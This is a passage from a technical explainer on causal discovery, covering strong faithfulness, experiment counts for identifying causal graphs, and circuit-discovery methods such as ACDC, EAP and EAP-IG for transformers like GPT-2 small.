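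Zhang and Spirtes therefore strengthened the assumption. A Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if

|ρ(X, Y | S)| > λ whenever S does not d-separate X and Y,

where ρ is the partial correlation and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Setting λ to zero gives back ordinary causal faithfulness. With any fixed positive λ, uniform consistency becomes possible. This rules out weak edges as well as near-cancellations. Their alternative, the k-constraint, permits weak edges and requires only that each partial correlation between two neighbours be at least k times the size of the direct effect. The triangle with the weight of 0.51 violates the k-constraint for any k above 0.02. The price is that the procedure must sometimes return "no conclusion".

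The measure-zero argument does not carry over to strong faithfulness, because each surface of exact violations becomes a slab with positive volume, whose thickness depends on λ. Uhler and colleagues studied how much of the space of possible weights these slabs fill. They gave every noise term variance 1 and drew every edge weight uniformly between −1 and 1.

Even the complete graph on three variables has six surfaces, one for each pair of variables with and without conditioning on the third. On some of them, the cancellation comes from conditioning on a common effect rather than from a second directed path. Suppose X₁ → X₂ has weight 0.25, and both variables affect X₃ with weight 0.5. The edge makes X₁ and X₂ positively correlated, but conditioning on X₃ adds a negative dependence that exactly cancels this correlation. PC would delete the edge between X₁ and X₂ although every weight is positive.

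The number of surfaces grows quickly in larger graphs. Uhler and colleagues proved lower bounds on the share of weights that violate λ-strong faithfulness for several families of graphs. With ten variables and λ = 0.01, their formulas give at least 9% for a tree, where only one path connects any two variables and violations come only from weak edges. The bound is 37% for a single ring, and above 99.9% for a graph in which one source affects one outcome through eight parallel intermediates.

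They also simulated 10,000 random graphs at each setting. For sparse graphs with ten variables, each joined to two others on average, they found these proportions of violations:

| λ | Share violating λ-strong faithfulness |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | about 70% |

An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.01 requires roughly 80,000 observations, and the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.001 requires nearly 8 million.

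Uhler and colleagues tested whether the violations come mostly from weak edges by excluding weights close to zero, with cut-offs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. This greatly reduced the violations in trees and somewhat reduced them in rings. It made hardly any difference in graphs with many parallel paths, because large effects can cancel as easily as small ones.

These proportions probably overstate how badly PC does. Ten variables have 45 pairs with 256 possible conditioning sets each, and one partial correlation below λ among those 11,520 is enough for a violation, even if it would make PC miss only one edge. PC also does not need all of those tests, but the proportions fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted only pairs joined by an edge and the smaller conditioning sets. The proportions also depend on the weights being drawn uniformly. They note that weights concentrated near zero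 would produce more violations, and weights concentrated near −1 and 1 would produce fewer.

### Systems that balance themselves

Both sides of that argument treat the weights as if they were independent random draws. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, objects that many of the systems scientists study exist because their parameters balance. She points out that rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, but we meet them constantly because we don't pick numbers at random.

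Her main example is species of sea slug that live in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water varies widely with the tides and seasons. Two ion pumps in the slugs' muscle cells together keep the concentration of ions inside the cell steady. External salinity affects this concentration in several ways, but salinity and concentration are statistically independent over the range the animals normally encounter. Slugs with poorly matched pumps would have tended to die before reproducing, so evolution would have favoured balanced parameter values. An investigator who did not already know that salinity affects the slugs' cells would conclude from the data that it has no effect.

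Andersen adds that a dataset can violate causal faithfulness even if the system does not. The imbalance between the paths may be smaller than the measurement error, or the system may correct itself between measurements. For example, if it returns to equilibrium within 50 milliseconds and the instrument takes a reading every 500, the readings can miss the disturbance. A well-chosen intervention could expose these cases, but choosing it generally requires the causal graph that the investigator is trying to find. Her argument may also apply to trained neural networks, whose weights come from optimisation rather than independent draws.

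Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover had made a similar objection about policy. *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition* (Steel, 2006) gives a version in which a city improves its roads, which leads people to drive faster and would cause more deaths. The city then hires just enough police to keep the number of deaths where it was. Steel replies that intending to balance the effects does not guarantee that they will balance. A process must also move the parameters towards the desired values, and there must be little random variation pushing them away.

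Weinberger offers a different defence, arguing that if two weights are coordinated, something must coordinate them, and the model should include it. In the road example, whatever determines how speeding affects deaths also influences the city's decision about police, so it is a common cause that the simple triangle omits. In the biological case, the problem is selection. Running raises body temperature directly and lowers it through sweating, and survival depends on how well the two mechanisms match. Survival is therefore a collider, and scientists condition on it whenever they study only living animals. If the population included the animals that died, the paths would not cancel on average. Causal faithfulness fails in the enlarged model only if the paths cancel for every value of the added variables.

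This defence preserves the principle but does little to help the investigator. PC also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and no selection, so its output is just as wrong whichever assumption fails. Nobody can measure the animals that evolution eliminated. Weinberger aims to justify using causal faithfulness through general principles of modelling, so that the case for it need not depend on how often cancellations occur. He does not claim that it never fails.

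### One identifying assumption among several

Even if exact cancellations are rare, causal faithfulness need not be the default assumption. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) argue in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that it is the default by convention. They compare it with covariance-faithfulness, which requires that a partial correlation be zero exactly when the graph has the corresponding d-separation. Covariance-faithfulness also identifies the Markov equivalence class, and it needs only the covariance matrix. The two assumptions are equivalent for Gaussian variables, but in general neither implies the other.

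To show this, they construct a case where only covariance-faithfulness fails. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ have independent non-Gaussian noise terms N₁, N₂ and N₃ with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X₁ := N₁
X₂ := X₁ + N₂
X₃ := 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃

Then X₂ = N₁ + N₂ and X₃ = N₁ − N₂ + N₃. Their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0, but they are still dependent, because two linear combinations that share non-Gaussian noise terms in this way cannot be independent. So causal faithfulness holds. In a second example, X₂ affects X₃ only by setting the sign of a symmetric noise term, which leaves the distribution of X₃ unchanged. X₂ and X₃ are therefore independent given X₁, which violates causal faithfulness, even though every partial correlation is non-zero.

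The original measure-zero argument was about linear Gaussian models, where the two assumptions are the same, so Kugler and colleagues conclude that it supports both equally. They also ask why researchers don't accept other assumptions, such as a known order in time or variances that increase along the causal order. Variances do tend to increase this way in common simulated benchmarks, and there is some evidence that they do in real data, yet benchmark designers usually try to remove the pattern.

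Their argument does not show that any of these alternatives is safer in general, and some of them also fail on the cancelling triangle from the start. Its variances are 1 for X, 5 for M and 1.25 for Y, so sorting by variance would put Y before M. Regressing each variable on the earlier ones would then give X → M ← Y, the same wrong graph that PC returns.

Non-Gaussian noise would expose the error, much as it reveals the direction between two variables. The collider model requires the noise V in the equation for M to be independent of Y. In terms of the true noise terms, V = 0.8U₂ − 0.4U₃ and Y = 0.5U₂ + U₃. These are uncorrelated, but they are not independent if U₂ and U₃ are uniform, so the collider model fails even though X and Y are still exactly independent.

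## How many interventions identify a whole causal graph?

An investigator who can run experiments can narrow down the graphs in an equivalence class. Randomising a variable, for example by coin toss, cuts every arrow into it, so anything that still depends on it must be downstream. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines worked out how many experiments it takes to find every arrow among N variables in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012, first published in 2005). They assume that one experiment can randomise several variables at once, each independently of the others, and that it reveals every independence in the resulting system.

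### What one experiment shows about a pair of variables

An experiment that randomises neither X nor Y is an adjacency test for that pair. Like ordinary observation, it shows whether an edge joins the two but may not show the edge's direction.

An experiment that randomises X and not Y is a directional test. If X and Y stay dependent whatever we condition on, then X → Y. If they don't, either Y → X or there is no edge. The test can't distinguish these two cases, because randomising X removes any arrow from Y to X.

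An experiment that randomises both cuts any arrow between them, so it gives zero information about the pair.

Each pair therefore needs either a directional test and an adjacency test, or two directional tests in opposite directions. An experiment that randomises K of the N variables is a directional test for K(N − K) pairs. Randomising four of eight variables gives 16 directional tests, 6 adjacency tests and no information about the other 6 pairs. Unshielded colliders sometimes reveal further directions without another experiment, but a complete graph has none, so they do not lower the worst-case count.

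### One variable at a time

With N ≥ 3 variables, N − 1 single-variable experiments are enough. The experimenter randomises every variable except one, each in its own experiment. Every pair then includes at least one randomised variable, so every pair gets a directional test. If both variables in a pair are randomised, the pair is tested in both directions. If only one is, any experiment on a third variable provides the adjacency test.

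Fewer experiments may not be enough to identify the graph. Suppose the experimenter has not intervened on two variables, A and B, and the true graph is complete, with A and B first in the causal order. Reversing the edge between A and B would not change the independences in any experiment. Choosing each target based on earlier results doesn't help in the worst case, because each target might come last among the variables whose order is still unknown.

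### The halving argument

Randomising many variables at once is much faster. Suppose the number of variables, N, is a power of two. The first experiment randomises half of the variables, which gives a directional test to every pair with one member in each half. The remaining pairs lie within the halves, and a second experiment splits both halves at once by randomising half of each. Every round halves the size of the groups, so after log₂ N rounds each group contains one variable and every pair has had a directional test. One round of plain observation then gives every pair an adjacency test, for a total of log₂ N + 1 rounds.

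For eight variables, the four experiments are:

| Experiment | Randomise | Only observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄ | X₅, X₆, X₇, X₈ |
| 2 | X₁, X₂, X₅, X₆ | X₃, X₄, X₇, X₈ |
| 3 | X₁, X₃, X₅, X₇ | X₂, X₄, X₆, X₈ |
| 4 | none | all eight |

For example, experiment 1 gives no information about X₃ and X₄, experiment 2 shows whether they share an edge, and experiment 3 shows whether X₃ causes X₄. The fourth experiment is needed only because the first three all randomise X₁ and so cannot reveal an arrow into it. Without X₁, the first three would identify the graph on the other seven variables.

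Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013), in *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*, connect this to a result Rényi published in 1961. Each variable gets a binary label with one digit per experiment, 1 if the experiment randomises it and 0 if not. In the first three experiments, X₃ has the label 101 and X₆ has 010. Two variables with the same label never get a directional test, so all labels must differ. No label may consist entirely of 1s, for the reason X₁ illustrates.

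These two conditions are also sufficient. If each of two labels has a 1 where the other has a 0, the pair gets directional tests both ways. Otherwise one label has a 1 wherever the other does, and somewhere else as well, which gives one directional test. That label also has a 0 somewhere, and the other label must have a 0 in the same place, which gives an adjacency test. K experiments can therefore handle up to 2ᴷ − 1 variables, and in the worst case no more. The smallest sufficient K is

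⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 1,000 variables this is 10 experiments, compared with 999 when the experimenter randomises one variable at a time.

Often nobody can manipulate half the system at once. If an experiment can randomise at most k variables, with k below N/2, Eberhardt and colleagues show that

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k

experiments are enough. They split the variables into groups of k, randomise every group but one in turn, and then apply the halving argument within the groups, two groups at a time. For 16 variables and k = 4, this takes 3 + 4 = 7 experiments.

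They also state that this number is necessary in the worst case, but a construction that Hyttinen and colleagues take from the combinatorics literature needs only six here. It arranges the 16 variables in a four-by-four grid and randomises three of the rows and three of the columns, one row or column per experiment. Any two variables differ in their row or their column, so all the labels differ, and each variable is randomised in at most two experiments. Five experiments would be too few, because 16 different five-digit labels contain at least 25 ones in total, and five experiments on four variables each supply only 20.

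### What a few interventions leave open

An experimenter may have data from only a few interventions. In *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, Hauser and Bühlmann (2011) work out which graphs remain indistinguishable in that case. They call the set of variables that one experiment randomises a target, and the collection of all targets a family. Plain observation counts as an experiment with an empty target.

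Their criterion extends the theorem of Verma and Pearl. Two DAGs are equivalent under a family of targets exactly when

1. they have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders, and
2. for every target in the family, they still have the same skeleton after we delete all arrows into that target.

The weather station example shows how intervening on a single variable can split a class. The records fit three graphs: altitude → temperature → snow cover, the reverse chain, and a fork in which temperature affects both of the others. Suppose experimenters use heaters and coolers to set the temperature at random, which cuts the arrows into temperature. The first graph keeps only the edge between temperature and snow cover, the second keeps only the edge between temperature and altitude, and the fork keeps both. The three skeletons now differ, so one experiment identifies the graph. Randomising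 altitude, even if it were possible, would be less informative. It would separate the first graph from the other two, but those two would still have the same skeleton.

The criterion requires the family of experiments to be conservative, meaning that each variable is left unrandomised in at least one experiment. Any family that includes plain observation is conservative. Without this condition, experiments can reveal less than observation alone. If X₁ and X₂ are the only variables and every experiment randomises X₁, the data cannot distinguish X₂ → X₁ from no edge, although plain observation could.

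Gamella, Taeb and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Gaussian Structural Causal Models under Unknown Interventions* that when each target is a single variable, the second condition means that the target has the same parents in both graphs. An intervention therefore orients every edge that touches its target, and the PC algorithm's propagation rules may then orient others. Suppose observational data leave a chain of ten variables undirected. If an experiment on one end shows an arrow leaving it, all nine edges must point the same way, because any reversal would create a new collider.

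Sparse graphs need far fewer experiments than the worst case. After observation, only the undirected edges still need to be oriented. Hyttinen and colleagues cite a theorem by Cai that the number of further experiments needed is log₂ c, rounded up, where c is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the variables so that no undirected edge joins two of the same colour. A chain needs two colours, so a single experiment that randomises every second variable orients the whole chain, whichever way its arrows run. A complete graph of N variables needs N colours, and therefore log₂ N experiments, rounded up.

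### Soft interventions

The interventions discussed so far have been hard, meaning that they cut the target off from its causes. A soft intervention changes how the target responds to its causes without cutting it off. For example, RNA interference often reduces a gene's activity only modestly, and other genes continue to regulate it.

Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018), in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions*, prove that soft interventions give the same equivalence classes as hard ones on the same targets, provided that observational data are also available. If X → Y, a soft intervention on Y changes the distribution of Y given X but not the distribution of X. If Y → X, it can change the distribution of X but not the distribution of X given Y. They represent the intervention by adding a node I to the graph with an arrow to the target. In the first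 case I → Y ← X is an unshielded collider, and in the second I → Y → X is a chain, so the two graphs are not Markov equivalent.

A soft intervention on X and a separate one on Y do not settle the direction of the edge between them without observational data from the undisturbed system. If X → Y, both the distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X differ between the two interventional datasets, and a model with Y → X can fit them equally well. Two hard interventions would settle the direction without observational data, because the variables stay dependent only when the experimenter randomises the cause.

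It also matters whether the investigator knows the interventions' targets. Gamella and colleagues show that in linear Gaussian models with unknown targets, interventions that only shift averages do not shrink the equivalence class. If the averages of X and Y both go up, the intervention may have raised X, which raised Y, or it may have raised both directly.

### What the counts assume

The bounds of Eberhardt and colleagues assume no hidden common causes, no cycles and no selection in the sample. They also assume that every independence test gives the right answer and that causal faithfulness holds in every experiment. The bounds therefore give the number of experiments needed without accounting for sample size. In practice the number of experiments and the sample size interact, and pooling data across experiments can reduce the amount each one needs. Hauser and Bühlmann (2013), in *Jointly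 interventional and observational data*, fit one Gaussian model to all the experiments together, which can work with as little as one data point per intervention. Pooling does not help if the data mix systems with different graphs. Eberhardt and colleagues treat such a mixture as having a hidden variable that determines which graph applies.

When there are hidden causes, single-variable experiments may not identify the whole causal graph, no matter how many are run. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N such experiments would always suffice, even with hidden causes, but *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt 2013) gives a counterexample. In it, X affects Z through Y, one hidden variable affects both X and Z, and another affects both Y and Z. Single-variable experiments can't determine whether X also has a direct arrow to Z.

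Randomising Y leaves X and Z dependent through the first hidden variable. Randomising X leaves them dependent through Y, and conditioning on Y doesn't help, because Y is a collider between X and the second hidden variable. Randomising Z cuts the arrow from X to Z. Eberhardt specifies two models, one with the arrow and one without, that produce identical distributions under observation and under every single-variable experiment, so no statistical method could distinguish them from those distributions. Randomising X and Y together does distinguish them. With N observed variables, the worst case requires at least one experiment that randomises all but one of them.

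Hyttinen and colleagues report that when the equations are linear, a set of experiments identifies the graph despite hidden causes, cycles and violations of causal faithfulness if and only if it satisfies the ordered pair condition. This condition requires that, for every ordered pair of variables (X, Y), some experiment randomises X and only observes Y.

In terms of the labels, no variable's set of experiments may contain another's. Giving each variable a different set of the same size ensures this. Five experiments form ten different pairs, enough for up to ten variables. Eight variables now need five experiments instead of four, and 100 variables need nine instead of seven. If each experiment can randomise only four of 16 variables, using all four rows and all four columns of the grid satisfies the condition with eight experiments. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*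 (2025) gives a general bound that yields the same number.

Linearity helps because effects along different paths add up, so one can subtract the indirect effect from the total to get the direct effect. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets*, use this to write a system of equations for all the effects. In the cancelling triangle from the previous section, raising X by one unit raises M by 2 and leaves Y unchanged, while raising M by one unit raises Y by 0.5. The direct effect of X on Y must therefore be 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1, although no single-variable experiment shows it directly.

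### Testing one edge without causal faithfulness

For equations of any form, an experimenter can test for an edge from X to Y by fixing every variable except X and Y, then varying X. The edge exists if Y changes under at least one setting of the fixed variables, and is absent otherwise. This test applies the definition of a direct effect. It doesn't require causal faithfulness, because fixing the other variables blocks any indirect path that could cancel the direct effect.

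N experiments cover the whole graph this way. Each one leaves a single variable alone, randomises the other N − 1, and tests each of them as a possible parent of that variable. Eight variables therefore need eight experiments instead of four, and each experiment may need many random settings. Suppose Y is 1 only when seven fair coins all land heads. Turning over one coin changes Y only if the other six show heads, which happens in one of every 64 random settings. For an arbitrary function of seven binary inputs, ruling out an edge could require checking every setting.

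This test can still miss an edge when there are hidden variables. Eberhardt constructs a model in which X affects Z directly for particular values of the hidden variables, but the effect averages out over them. Randomising X and Y together then shows no dependence between X and Z. Fixing the hidden variables as well would reveal the edge, but that requires being able to measure or control them.

Some weaker assumptions avoid the need to randomise nearly every variable. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) requires only that randomising a variable shift the distribution of everything downstream by more than some threshold ε. This assumption can hold with hidden common causes, but not when causal effects cancel exactly. The paper also replaces the worst case with an average over random graphs and randomly chosen single-variable targets. In dense graphs,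 the expected share of wrongly oriented edges goes to zero as the number of variables grows, while in sparse graphs the paper guarantees only that it stays below a constant.

### The count for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, or 156 components. Since 156 lies between 2⁷ and 2⁸, the halving argument gives eight experiments. The other designs would need these numbers:

| Design | Main assumptions | Experiments |
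|---|---|---|
| One component at a time | No hidden causes or cycles; causal faithfulness | 155 |
| Any number at once | The same | 8 |
| Any number at once, every ordered pair | Linear equations | 10 |
| All but one each time | No hidden variable that averages an effect away | 156 |

The count of eight interventions rests on assumptions that a transformer does not fully meet. The embedding feeds every component, so leaving it out of the graph would create a hidden common cause. Including it and the final output brings the graph to 158 nodes, for which the count is still eight. A more serious problem is that each component's output is an exact function of its inputs, with no noise of its own. PC deleted the true edge between the alarm and the phone call under this same condition.

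Even if the eight experiments worked perfectly, they would only recover wiring that we already know from the code. Hyttinen and colleagues note that a pair of variables needs no directional test if background knowledge already settles its edge. Here the code settles every edge, so we need no experiments to find the wiring, though we may still need ablations to find the circuit for a task.

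## What is left to discover when the computation graph is known?

A transformer's code gives the direction of every possible edge, so the investigator can skip much of the work that causal discovery algorithms do. But those algorithms also rely on noise to tell variables apart, and a trained network's components add no noise of their own.

### What a known order contributes

Markov equivalent graphs have the same skeleton. When the order of the variables is known, each skeleton can be oriented in only one way, so each Markov equivalence class contains a single graph. For example, three variables in a known order have three possible edges and therefore 2³ = 8 graphs, each in its own class. Without the order, there are 25 graphs in 11 classes.

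A known order also makes causal faithfulness less important, as the cancelling triangle showed. To decide whether X → Y is an edge, an investigator can test whether X and Y are independent given everything else that comes before Y. In the XOR example, this test recovers both edges that PC deleted, because X and Z can each still vary when the other is fixed.

### What determinism takes away

In a neural network, fixing one activation often fixes others, because every activation is a function of the input. Suppose heads A and B both output 1 on half of the prompts in a dataset and 0 on the rest, always in agreement. A later head C outputs 2 when they output 1, and 0 otherwise. Three mechanisms fit these data equally well:

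- C := 2A
- C := 2B
- C := A + B

Knowing the order doesn't help, since A and B both come before C. If we condition on B, A is constant, so C is trivially independent of A. If we condition on A, C is independent of B for the same reason. The test above would delete both edges and leave C without a cause. Conditioning on the whole input would be worse, because every activation would be constant.

Patching distinguishes the three mechanisms in one run. We take a prompt on which A and B are both 1 and overwrite A's output with the 0 from another prompt. C then falls to 0 under the first mechanism, stays at 2 under the second and falls to 1 under the third. No prompt in the dataset combines A = 0 with B = 1, so the patched run can separate mechanisms that behave identically on the dataset. The result therefore concerns how the network is built.

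### Wiring, effects and relevance

The edges in the code depend partly on how the investigator draws the graph. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note that nodes can be as small as single neurons and each component can have a separate node for every token position. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) work with image models and merge the inputs of all heads in a layer into one node. Merged this way, a model with the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small would have 2,041 edges instead of 11,611 or 32,491.

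Many edges in the computation graph have some effect, however small. Changing any earlier component's output changes the input to a later one, which changes the later one's output unless its weights cancel the change exactly. Testing each edge while holding everything else fixed would therefore probably recover most of the graph.

Circuit researchers look for the edges that matter for one task, a much smaller set than the full graph. To find them, they must choose prompts, a performance measure and a threshold for keeping an edge. Conmy and colleagues illustrate this with the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. In the corrupted prompts, the starting year ends in 01, so the model has no reason to prefer numbers above 17. An edge that carries the year to later layers matters for this task, but one that carries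 the word "war" may not, even if it strongly affects other predictions.

### Choosing a subgraph

These choices turn circuit discovery into an optimisation problem. Let E be the set of edges in the computation graph and C a candidate circuit. The aim is to find

the smallest C ⊆ E such that D(E, C) ≤ τ,

where D measures how much the output changes when we ablate every edge outside C, and τ is the largest change we will accept. The full graph always qualifies, because it leaves nothing to ablate, so the difficulty lies in making C small.

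Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the ablation as a formula for the input to each component v:

input(v) = Σᵤ [iᵤᵥ zᵤ + (1 − iᵤᵥ) z′ᵤ]

The sum runs over all earlier components u. The indicator iᵤᵥ is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. The term z′ᵤ is the output of u on the corrupted prompt, and zᵤ is its output in the current run. The current output can differ from the clean one because u may have received some corrupted inputs.

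Conmy and colleagues measure the change in output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the full model's probability for each token and q is the circuit's. If the model gives two tokens 50% each and the circuit gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02. Żukowska and colleagues instead require the circuit's performance to be at most ε below the full model's. A circuit that outperforms the model would pass their test but could still have a large KL divergence.

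"Smallest" can also mean several things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows this with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines six components by XOR (⊕). The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0. Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the network outputs x₂.

The first three components form the circuit x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁. Removing any one of them gives a wrong output, so a search that tries one removal at a time would stop here. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves the first component, which is correct by itself. Hadad and colleagues call this circuit locally minimal. A circuit is subset-minimal if removing any set of its components, of any size, gives a wrong output. The second and fourth components form such a circuit, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and neither is correct alone, but it is still twice the size of the smallest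 circuit.

Removing components one at a time would be safer if adding components to a circuit that passes the test could never make it fail. Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity and prove that, when it holds, a single greedy sweep returns a subset-minimal circuit. The toy network lacks this property because the first component passes alone but fails once we add one copy of x₁. Without monotonicity, an investigator can repeat the sweep until removing any single component makes the circuit fail, but this may take about n² tests for n components and guarantees only local minimality.

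### ACDC

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, is a greedy search of this kind over edges.

1. It sorts the components from the output back to the input and begins with the full graph as its current subgraph, H.
2. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time, by default from later layers to earlier ones.
3. It removes an edge temporarily by overwriting what the edge carries with the activation from the corrupted prompt. All previously deleted edges stay corrupted too.
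4. It runs the model on the dataset and measures the KL divergence from the full model. If removing the edge raised the divergence by less than τ, it deletes the edge permanently. Otherwise it puts the edge back.
5. It moves to the next component and continues until it reaches the input.

ACDC works backwards, so it tests a component's outputs before its inputs. If it removes all the outputs, the inputs cannot affect anything, so it deletes them too.

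Greedy removal can delete one of two redundant edges. Suppose heads A and B each send 1 to a later component on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model's score on the task is the smaller of 1 and their sum. Either head is enough for a full score, so this is an OR gate. If ACDC tests the edge from B first, the score stays at 1, so it deletes that edge. When it then tests the edge from A, the score drops to 0, so it keeps that edge. If it tested the edge from A first, it would delete that edge and keep the one from B.

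The order in which ACDC tested edges changed the results in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments. Bayat Makou and colleagues add that when pathways are redundant, small differences in the prompts can change which edges greedy pruning keeps.

The threshold τ in step 4 limits the increase in divergence from each deletion, but the optimisation problem requires a limit on the total. With τ = 0.01, 30,000 deletions could raise the divergence by up to 300. Most deletions presumably raise it by far less than τ, but the investigator has to check the final circuit separately. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, describes a version of the rule that compares each candidate with the full model, which would limit the total.

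On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. There are about 10²¹⁰ possible sets of 68 edges, but ACDC needs at most one test per edge. However, each test is a run over the whole dataset, and larger models have more edges and take longer to run.

The choice of metric also affects what ACDC can find. Some heads in the IOI circuit lower the score of the correct name, so deleting them improves the logit difference. Conmy and colleagues could not recover these heads with that metric, and recovered them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

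### Replacing runs with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. It uses the gradient of a loss L, which is the task score with its sign reversed. The estimated rise in loss from corrupting the edge from u to v is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL,

where ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. The formula multiplies the change in the edge's activation by the slope of the loss, as if the slope stayed constant all the way.

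EAP is fast because all edges into v add to the same input and therefore share one gradient. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component in the model, and one forward pass on each prompt records the activations. These passes are enough to score all 32,491 edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) then sorts the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k.

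The estimate goes wrong when the slope of the score changes between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose a single head sends 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the score is again the total or 1, whichever is smaller. Corrupting the edge lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the score is flat around 2, so its gradient there is zero and EAP gives the edge no importance. The same problem rules out KL divergence as the loss for EAP, because the divergence between the model and itself is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero.

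Hanna and colleagues address this with integrated gradients, in a method called EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps and average the gradient over the steps:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which takes five gradient computations instead of one. If the head's output in the example rises in proportion to the blend, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The score has slope 1 at the first two values and slope 0 at the other three, so the average slope is 0.4. Multiplying this by the output's change of 2 gives an estimate of 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

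In the OR gate, A and B rise together as the prompts blend, and their sum passes through the same five values. Each edge changes by 1, so each gets a score of 0.4.

| Method | One head sending 2 | Two heads sending 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge alone | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| ACDC | keeps the edge | keeps one of the two |

EAP-IG therefore finds both redundant edges in this example, although patching either one alone has no effect. This is an error if the aim is to estimate single-edge effects, but it may be useful for finding every edge that takes part in the behaviour.

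Exact single-edge patching does not always produce better circuits than its approximations. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) lists IOI benchmark results that include the circuit–model difference (CMD), which measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model. In GPT-2 small, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 and a variant of EAP-IG had 0.03. In the larger model Qwen-2.5, exact patching had 0.49 and the EAP-IG variant had 0.01. Evidently, scoring edges one at a time can be a bigger problem than errors in the scores.

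### Learning which edges to keep

Another approach trains the choice of edges directly. Each edge gets a mask, a number that is 1 if the edge stays and 0 if it goes, and gradient descent adjusts all the masks together while the model's own weights stay frozen. A mask that can only be 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, give each edge an adjustable number l and compute

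s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / T),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the temperature T controls how sharply s moves towards 0 or 1. The mask is 1 if s is above one half. This happens with probability σ(l), so an edge with l = 2 stays in about 88% of the samples. The forward pass uses the 0 or 1, while the backward pass uses the gradient of s.

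DiscoGP, a method from Yu and colleagues, can learn masks for individual weights as well as for edges. It minimises a combination of three losses. The first is low when the circuit predicts the same answer as the full model, the second when few edges and weights remain, and the third when the rest of the network performs no better than chance. In the OR gate, the first two losses would favour keeping just one head. But if the circuit contains only A, the rest of the network still has B and can do the task, so the third loss favours including both.

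DiscoGP removes an edge by setting it to zero rather than substituting activations from another prompt, which Yu and colleagues argue can retain information about the task. But zeroing also removes any constant offset that later layers depend on, so a circuit learned this way may include edges that only supply such an offset.

Learned masks take interactions between edges into account, but training them can take a lot of compute. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) used 32 H100 GPUs for CodeLlama-13B and reports that edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster on small datasets. Even very sparse circuits in large models can have hundreds of edges, which makes them hard to interpret.

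### Methods in current use

Most methods now score every component or edge and then select a subset, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes. EAP-IG is the usual starting point. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a version that blends the inputs has the best average performance on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a set of standard models and tasks published in 2025. *CircuitKIT* recommends EAP-IG as the default. It also offers EAP-GP, which takes about twice as much compute and can give sharper scores where the gradient flattens out along the straight path between the two prompts.

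Several newer methods improve one of the stages. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (2025) uses EAP-IG scores as the starting values for learned edge masks, and this improved performance across tasks. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection* (2025) selects edges by integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimising yes-or-no choices under constraints. This method needs so much computation that it was tested on only some of the benchmark's models and tasks.

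ACDC's sequential approach is also still used. Żukowska and colleagues adapted it to image models and found circuits up to ten times sparser than those of earlier methods.

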